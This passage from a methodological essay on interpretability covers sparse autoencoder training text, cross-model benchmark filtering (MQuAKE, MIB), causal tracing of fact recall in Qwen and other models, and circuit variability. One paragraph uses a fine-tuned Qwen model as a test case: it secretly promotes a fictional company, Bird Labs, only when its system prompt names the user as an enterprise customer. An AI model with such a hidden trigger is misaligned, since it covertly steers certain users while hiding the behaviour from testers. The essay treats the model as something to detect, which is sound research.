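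Base and chat versions of a model are an easy case, because the chat version is trained from the base. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved autoencoder weights between models of different sizes by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They concluded that small and large models represent text in very similar ways. This makes it more plausible that the same training text would suit both, though they studied the transfer of trained autoencoders, not the choice of text.

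An autoencoder trained on unsuitable text may also be repairable. Kissane and colleagues adapted their Mistral-7B base autoencoder to the chat model with 5 million tokens. The adapted autoencoder reconstructed activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Lim and colleagues realign an autoencoder using only unlabelled activations from the new text. But their method doesn't change how the features fire, so it probably can't add a feature that the original text was too narrow to reveal.

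Gupte and colleagues show why reconstruction alone is not enough to judge such a repair. They trained Pythia-160M further, then adapted its old autoencoder to the new activations. Reconstruction largely recovered, but classifiers that used only the one, two or five most relevant features still did worse than in a control model, while classifiers that used all the features did about as well. The information was still there but spread across more features, which makes each one harder to interpret. The same repair left no consistent loss of this kind in Gemma-2-2B.

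### What self-generated text may leave out

A model that starts from an empty page will mostly write common kinds of text. Some behaviour appears only after unusual input, which the model may never write for itself. One fine-tuned Qwen model discussed earlier promotes the fictional company Bird Labs only when its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. Suppose that such a model writes a suitable prompt once in 10 million texts. A set of 100 million tokens contains about 195,000 texts of 512 tokens, the length that Cho and colleagues used for most models. The probability that none of them contains the prompt is

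(1 − 1/10,000,000)^195,000 ≈ 0.98

An autoencoder trained on this set would almost certainly have no examples of the behaviour to learn from. Web text would probably lack them too, because the trigger is an artificial prompt, but web text may cover rare subjects and styles better.

Cho and colleagues measured only the variety of tokens. The text Gemma 2 2B generated contained 93.4 per cent of its vocabulary, leaving out almost 17,000 tokens. Only 0.4 per cent of the vocabulary, or about 1,000 tokens, appeared at the start of a text. They suggest sampling at a higher temperature or choosing the first token more evenly. Either change would add variety but make the text less like what the model normally writes.

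Gupte and colleagues provide indirect evidence that self-generated text loses information. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, each time only on text that the model had written after the previous round. Control models received the same amount of real text. They then tested the models on real text that none of them had seen. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. But the losses built up over five rounds, and they did not train autoencoders on text generated by an unchanged model.

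No published study seems to measure whether autoencoders trained on self-generated text miss rare behaviour. A researcher could test this on a model with a known trigger, such as the one that promotes Bird Labs. They would train one autoencoder on the model's own text, another on web text and a third on text that includes the trigger, then check which had a feature for the behaviour.

Researchers can also add examples of a behaviour to a general corpus. According to Kissane and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found that an autoencoder learned more features related to bioweapons when its training text included extra synthetic text about them. This only helps with behaviour that researchers already know to look for.

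## How can models be compared if each needs its own examples?

Two models that work identically can give different average results if one recalls the fact in more of its examples. Giving each scenario equal weight removes this difference. Suppose that, in both models, restoring a certain internal state recovers 0.8 of the answer's lost probability when the model recalls the fact, and 0.2 when it relies on a heuristic. The first model recalls the fact in 80 per cent of its examples and the second in 40 per cent. The average effects are

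first model: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

second model: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

If the researcher instead calculates the effect for each scenario and gives both scenarios equal weight, both models come out at 0.50.

The mix of examples can also hide a real difference. Suppose a third model recalls the fact in 80 per cent of its examples, but the state recovers only 0.5 of the lost probability on those. Its average over all examples is 0.44, the same as the second model's.

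Equal weighting depends on accurate scenario labels. If a quarter of the facts labeled as recall for the second model were actually heuristic, the measured effect for recall would fall from 0.8 to 0.65, and the equally weighted average from 0.50 to about 0.43. Many comparisons between models have no scenario labels, so researchers must make the examples comparable in another way.

### Reusing a set filtered with one model

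The simplest way is to build a dataset for one model and run it on others, as researchers have done with *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for knowledge editing. Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained model, and *MQuAKE* tests whether the edited model also correctly answers questions that depend on the changed fact. For example, after an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model should give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister.

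Each question depends on a chain of two to four facts. Zhong and colleagues planned to work mainly with GPT-J, so they dropped every chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not recall. They then used the same questions for Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. The table gives results before and after editing with ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing:

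| | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls every fact in the chain, before editing | 100.0% | 62.4% |
| Answers the question, before editing | 40.5% | 30.2% |
| Recalls every fact in the changed chain, after editing | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Answers the question, after editing | 7.4% | 6.9% |

GPT-J scores higher than Vicuna-7B before editing, but the published averages don't show which is better at combining facts. The filter guaranteed that GPT-J had every fact, while Vicuna-7B failed to recall at least one in 37.6 per cent of cases. If Vicuna-7B answered correctly only when it had every fact, its success rate when it did was 30.2 / 62.4, or 48 per cent, which is higher than GPT-J's. For GPT-J to be better on chains that both models know, Vicuna-7B would have to have correctly answered more than 13 per cent of the questions for which it lacked a fact. That is possible, because a model can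 guess the answer.

The filter matters less after editing, since the edit supplies some of the facts. Vicuna-7B then recalled the whole chain more often than GPT-J did, so missing facts don't explain Vicuna-7B's slightly lower score. Missing facts do affect the drop in accuracy, which was 33.1 percentage points for GPT-J and 23.3 for Vicuna-7B. GPT-J's accuracy could drop more because it started higher, partly as a result of the filter.

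Later studies have used the benchmark with models less closely tied to GPT-J. *K-Edit* (2025) compared two editing methods on GPT-J and Falcon-7b, and its own method had a larger relative advantage on Falcon-7b. It treats GPT-J's accuracy before editing, 43.4 per cent in its tests, as a rough upper limit for GPT-J after editing. Falcon-7b would need its own limit, because nobody chose the questions to suit it. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct on a 3,000-item version of the benchmark.

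*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) used 200 of the questions with LLaMA3-8B. It counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A model that never learned the old answer could pass this test more easily, so gaps in its knowledge might raise its score.

These problems mainly affect comparisons between models. When a researcher compares two editing methods on Falcon-7b alone, the same facts are missing for both, so the comparison is fairer.

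Filtering the examples again for each model only partly helps. *ACE* (2025), which tested GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, kept only the cases in which the unedited model reasoned correctly. This removes questions that Qwen3-8B can't answer, but it can't restore the facts that Zhong and colleagues had dropped because GPT-J failed to recall them. Qwen3-8B is therefore tested only on facts that GPT-J, a much older model, could also recall. If filtering leaves a different subset for each model, the scores again come from different questions.

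### One fixed set for every model

Another approach is to choose tasks that depend less on what a model has stored. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues give every model the same examples of four tasks. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". The others are arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

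Every prompt also has fixed counterfactual versions, which supply the replacement states for activation patching. Mueller and colleagues fix them because they partly define the task, so two models with different counterfactuals would be doing different tasks. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model picks the right name over the random one, not how it produces the right name from scratch.

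Even with a fixed set of examples, some models fail the task. On the easier science questions, Llama-3.1 8B scored 93 per cent, Gemma-2 2B 79 per cent, Qwen-2.5 0.5B 73 per cent and GPT-2 Small 3 per cent. Mueller and colleagues mostly handle this by leaving out some combinations of model and task. Their circuit results include GPT-2 Small only on the task with names, and only Llama on the harder science questions. They omit Gemma and Qwen from arithmetic for another reason, which is that these models split numbers into single digits.

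Whether a model fails a task depends on how its answers are scored. When models could produce any word, GPT-2 Small correctly completed 92 per cent of the sentences containing names, and the much larger Llama only 71 per cent. When Mueller and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two names, every model scored 100 per cent. With this more lenient scoring, the combinations of model and task in their circuit results would fit a cut-off somewhere between 73 and 79 per cent, except for arithmetic.

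Leaving out failing models is sensible, given how MIB evaluates circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to account for some behaviour. To test one, researchers replace the signals everywhere else and see how much of the behaviour remains. Let m be the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a model N is

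f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(∅) is the gap after researchers have replaced every component. A value of 1 means that the circuit produces the same gap as the whole model. Dividing by the model's own result makes models of different ability more comparable, but it breaks down when a model can barely do the task. Suppose the denominator is 4 for one model and 0.2 for another. An error of 0.1 in m(C) would change f by 0.025 in the first model and by 0.5 in the second.

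Another part of MIB is about finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer. Here Mueller and colleagues drop every example for which the model gets the original or any of the counterfactuals wrong, so the fixed set becomes a different set for each model. When the easier science questions had both new letters and a new order of answers, Llama got 85 per cent right and Gemma 55 per cent. Of 1,188 test questions, that would leave at most about 1,010 for Llama and 650 for Gemma, and Gemma's are probably easier on average.

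This does little harm to MIB's main purpose, comparing interpretability methods, but its results also show how a method can make two models look different. Mueller and colleagues scored each method by how far its circuits were from matching the whole model's behaviour, with 0 being best. On the sentences with names, activation patching of single connections scored 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen. Random circuits scored 0.75 in GPT-2 Small and 0.72 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. A researcher who had used only this method might have concluded that Qwen has no clear circuit for the task, although faster methods scored 0.01 to 0.03 on the same model.

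### Keeping only examples that work in every model

For stored facts, a researcher can build a fixed set by testing a large pool of prompts on every model and keeping only those that pass on all of them. Any difference between the models' results then can't come from using different prompts.

The set shrinks with every model that joins the comparison. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,000 facts that one model recalls, and each further model recalls 85 per cent of those that remain. After 17 models, the number left is

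1,000 × 0.85¹⁶ ≈ 74

In practice the losses would slow down, because the facts left after the first few models are ones that most models can recall. The final set therefore consists mostly of famous facts, which models tend to recall with high probability. The main weakness of the design is that its results may not hold for obscure facts.

The need for shared examples can also affect which models researchers compare. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared versions of a small transformer they had trained to predict steps in formal proofs. They focused on versions trained with reinforcement learning, because these were more accurate and so solved more of the same prompts. That is reasonable for their purpose, but circuits in less accurate versions may differ.

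A model can answer correctly without recalling the fact, so a stricter researcher would also require every model to pass the scenario checks, which would shrink the set further.

### Does Qwen recall facts differently?

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* finds that early attention matters more than MLPs for recall in Qwen-based models. This is a good test of these problems, because the choice of facts could explain the finding.

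The paper does not state whether all 17 models shared the same 100 CounterFact sentences. If each model had its own, Qwen's sentences might have covered different relations or included more answers inferred from names.

An additional experiment in the paper addresses part of this concern, although it had a different purpose. It tested whether early attention matters in Qwen because it joins the pieces of names that span several tokens. The experiment used 100 prompts with single-token subjects, paraphrased until all models gave the same predictions, and repeated the restoration part of causal tracing on four models. Early MLPs still had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. Qwen-2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is based on Qwen, still showed stronger effects in early attention than the GPT models. Different prompts therefore can't explain the contrast between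 these four models.

The models could still have reached the same answers in different ways. But a different mix of recall and heuristics could reverse the order of attention and MLPs only if early attention matters more on some kind of prompt even in GPT-2 XL, and Qwen's sample contains many such prompts. If MLPs had the larger effect in every scenario, they would also have the larger effect on average, whatever the mix.

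Suppose that, in both models, MLPs lead attention by 0.2 on recalled facts, while attention leads by 0.1 on heuristic answers. Attention would then lead on average only if more than two-thirds of the sample were heuristic answers. That share seems high for Qwen alone, so the mix of scenarios probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, though it could affect the size of the contrast. Tracing attention and MLPs separately on PRISM sets for GPT-2 XL and Qwen would answer the question directly.

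The type of intervention casts more doubt on the claim than the choice of facts does. For each model, the researchers picked the layers where the effects were most concentrated and held their outputs at the corrupted values. The table shows how much this reduced the average indirect effect:

| Model | Attention held | MLP held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
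| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On this measure, Qwen depends on attention less than GPT-2 XL does. The researchers put more trust in removing the outputs completely, because information can take other routes through attention when they block a single layer. The finding about Qwen therefore depends partly on whether they are right to trust that method more.

The pattern also doesn't follow model families exactly. Removing early attention clearly harmed LLaMA-3.2-3B, early attention had a large effect in GPT-2 Large, and the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were inconsistent. The researchers found no single design feature that explained the differences. For example, LLaMA-3.2-1B has a vocabulary nearly as large as Qwen's but behaves more like GPT-2 XL.

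The DeepSeek models mostly resemble the models from which DeepSeek made them. For instance, the one based on Llama 3.1 8B depends on early MLPs, while the 14-billion-parameter model based on Qwen uses both early attention and early MLPs. However, the DeepSeek models probably inherited most of their facts as well as their design, so either could explain the resemblance.

### Matching separate sets

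Researchers who want to include obscure facts can build a set for each model and then match the sets. They can sort each model's examples into groups by relation, popularity and scenario, then keep the same number from each group for every model. Suppose one model recalls 60 well-known capitals and 40 well-known birthplaces, and another recalls 150 and 30. Each model's set would then have 60 capitals and 30 birthplaces, but the two sets need not contain the same facts.

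Discarding examples is wasteful, so a researcher could instead keep them all and use the same weights for both models:

matched effect = Σ_c v_c × (average effect in cell c)

Here v_c is the weight of cell c, and the weights add up to 1. The equal weighting of recall and heuristics at the start of this section is the simplest case, with two cells, each with a weight of 0.5. Even this design has to leave out cells that are empty in one model, so it can't compare how two models recall facts that only one of them has.

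The three PRISM datasets come close to this design because they share their relations, popularity cut-off and scenario definitions. But equal numbers of rows per scenario don't guarantee equal shares of each relation, so a strict comparison would need further matching. There would also be too few facts for this, because GPT-2 XL's exact recall set has only 191. With seven relations and two popularity bands, that is an average of fewer than 14 facts for each combination of relation and band.

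Matching facts by popularity is imperfect. A weak model recalls few obscure facts, and those may be unusual, perhaps because its training text happened to repeat them. A stronger model may recall most facts with the same number of page views. The two sets would then match in popularity but differ in how well each model has learned its facts.

Matching on the probability of the answer as well would reduce this problem, and there is good reason to do it because probability affects causal tracing. But if one model gives recalled answers lower probabilities because its retrieval works less well, this matching would hide part of the difference the researcher wants to find. It therefore makes sense to report the results with and without this matching, and to check them on the facts that both models recall.

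### Explaining the wrong answers too

All of these designs discard prompts that a model answers incorrectly. A researcher could instead explain whatever the model outputs, including its mistakes. In causal tracing, this would mean measuring the probability of the model's own answer, such as "Arctic fox" for Greenland's national animal, instead of the probability of the correct answer. Every model could then keep the same list of prompts, even if it answered some of them incorrectly.

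In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured, on most of their tasks, how often a circuit gives the same answer as the whole model on new prompts, whether or not that answer is right. They compared this with a common measure of faithfulness, based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs of equally large circuits, depending on the method used to find them, the circuit that agreed with the model less often scored better on the common measure.

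Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the replaced signals outside the circuit, which give the remaining components unfamiliar inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the preference reversed in 96. Their own measure is also affected, because it too replaces signals outside the circuit. Still, the result means that scoring could lead to a good circuit being chosen in one model and a poor one in another, even if the two models have similar mechanisms.

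Including prompts that a model answers wrongly lets researchers test every model on the same examples, but the mix of recall and guesswork can still differ between models. If one model recalls a fact and the other guesses wrongly, a researcher who traces both answers is comparing two different processes. Averaging the results over all the prompts shows how each model responds to that list, which is a legitimate thing to study. The average doesn't show whether the models recall facts in the same way unless the researcher also separates the cases of recall from the rest.

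The approach also makes labeling harder. PRISM can use the recorded fact to rule out some guesses when an answer is correct, but the researcher has to distinguish a failed recall from a heuristic or a random guess without that help when the answer is wrong. WACK's test for known questions helps make this distinction.

### How much circuits vary within one model

A difference between two models means little if one model's results differ just as much between two samples of examples. Several studies from 2026 measured this variation.

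In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a sequence of tokens followed by the beginning of the same sequence, which the models had to continue. They kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted a circuit three times for each of these five conditions in each model, for a total of 75 circuits.

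The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested connections found for one band on the others, the connections generally helped there too. In all but the smallest model, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The circuits also differed when they repeated the extraction on the same band, so much of the variation came from the extraction method rather than from how the models process common and rare tokens.

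The tests could have missed a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for answering from memory. They first confirmed that the rules used different components in six of these models, and their tests then detected the difference. This makes the negative result for the copying task more convincing. It doesn't show that recall and heuristics also share a circuit, since they may differ as much as the two rules do.

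Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the amount of variation depends on the size of the parts. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, using six tasks and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They then measured how much of each circuit consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits:

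reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

Reuse is measured against the set of parts that recur in at least half of the examples' circuits. Median reuse was 88.6 per cent when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP sublayers, but only 3.9 per cent when they were single neurons. It would therefore be no more remarkable for two models of the same design to share few neurons than for two examples in one model to do so.

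High reuse isn't enough to show that a circuit is specific to a task. Removing the circuit of heads and MLPs for one task hurt performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuits for other tasks. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of these circuits. Someone who compared the models using only factual prompts might conclude that this reflects how Gemma stores facts, but MLPs dominated its circuits for other tasks too. The claim about Qwen needs a similar control, with prompts that don't involve facts, to show that early attention matters for recall in particular.

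The choice of method can affect the resulting circuit more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani used two fast approximations of activation patching. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Sheng and Fu show that tie-breaking can also change the result of a comparison. Two versions of their model shared many attention heads when a fixed rule chose among heads with equal scores, but far fewer when the choice was random.

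Average effects, such as those from causal tracing, vary with the sample as well. Suppose the effect of a state has a standard deviation of 0.3 from one fact to another. With 100 facts per model, the standard error of each average is 0.03, and that of the difference between two models with independent samples is

√(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.042

A gap of less than about 0.08 could then easily arise from the choice of facts.

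For circuits, the researcher can split each model's examples in two, extract a circuit from each half, and use the difference between those two circuits as a baseline for comparing models. Testing whether two models' circuits do the same thing is harder. Bayat Makou and colleagues could try a circuit on other inputs because they stayed within one model, but a researcher can't place a circuit from GPT-2 XL directly into Qwen because the two models' layers and heads don't correspond.

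The same kind of test can still show whether the source of the examples matters. A researcher would extract one circuit from Qwen using facts selected for GPT-2 XL and another using facts selected for Qwen, then test both circuits on both sets. If they work equally well on both sets, the GPT-2 XL facts were good enough for that finding. As a baseline, the researcher would also split Qwen's facts in half, extract a circuit from Qwen with each half, and test each circuit on the other half. If the circuit found with GPT-2 XL's facts falls short on Qwen's facts by more than this baseline, the researcher would have direct evidence that the examples did not transfer.
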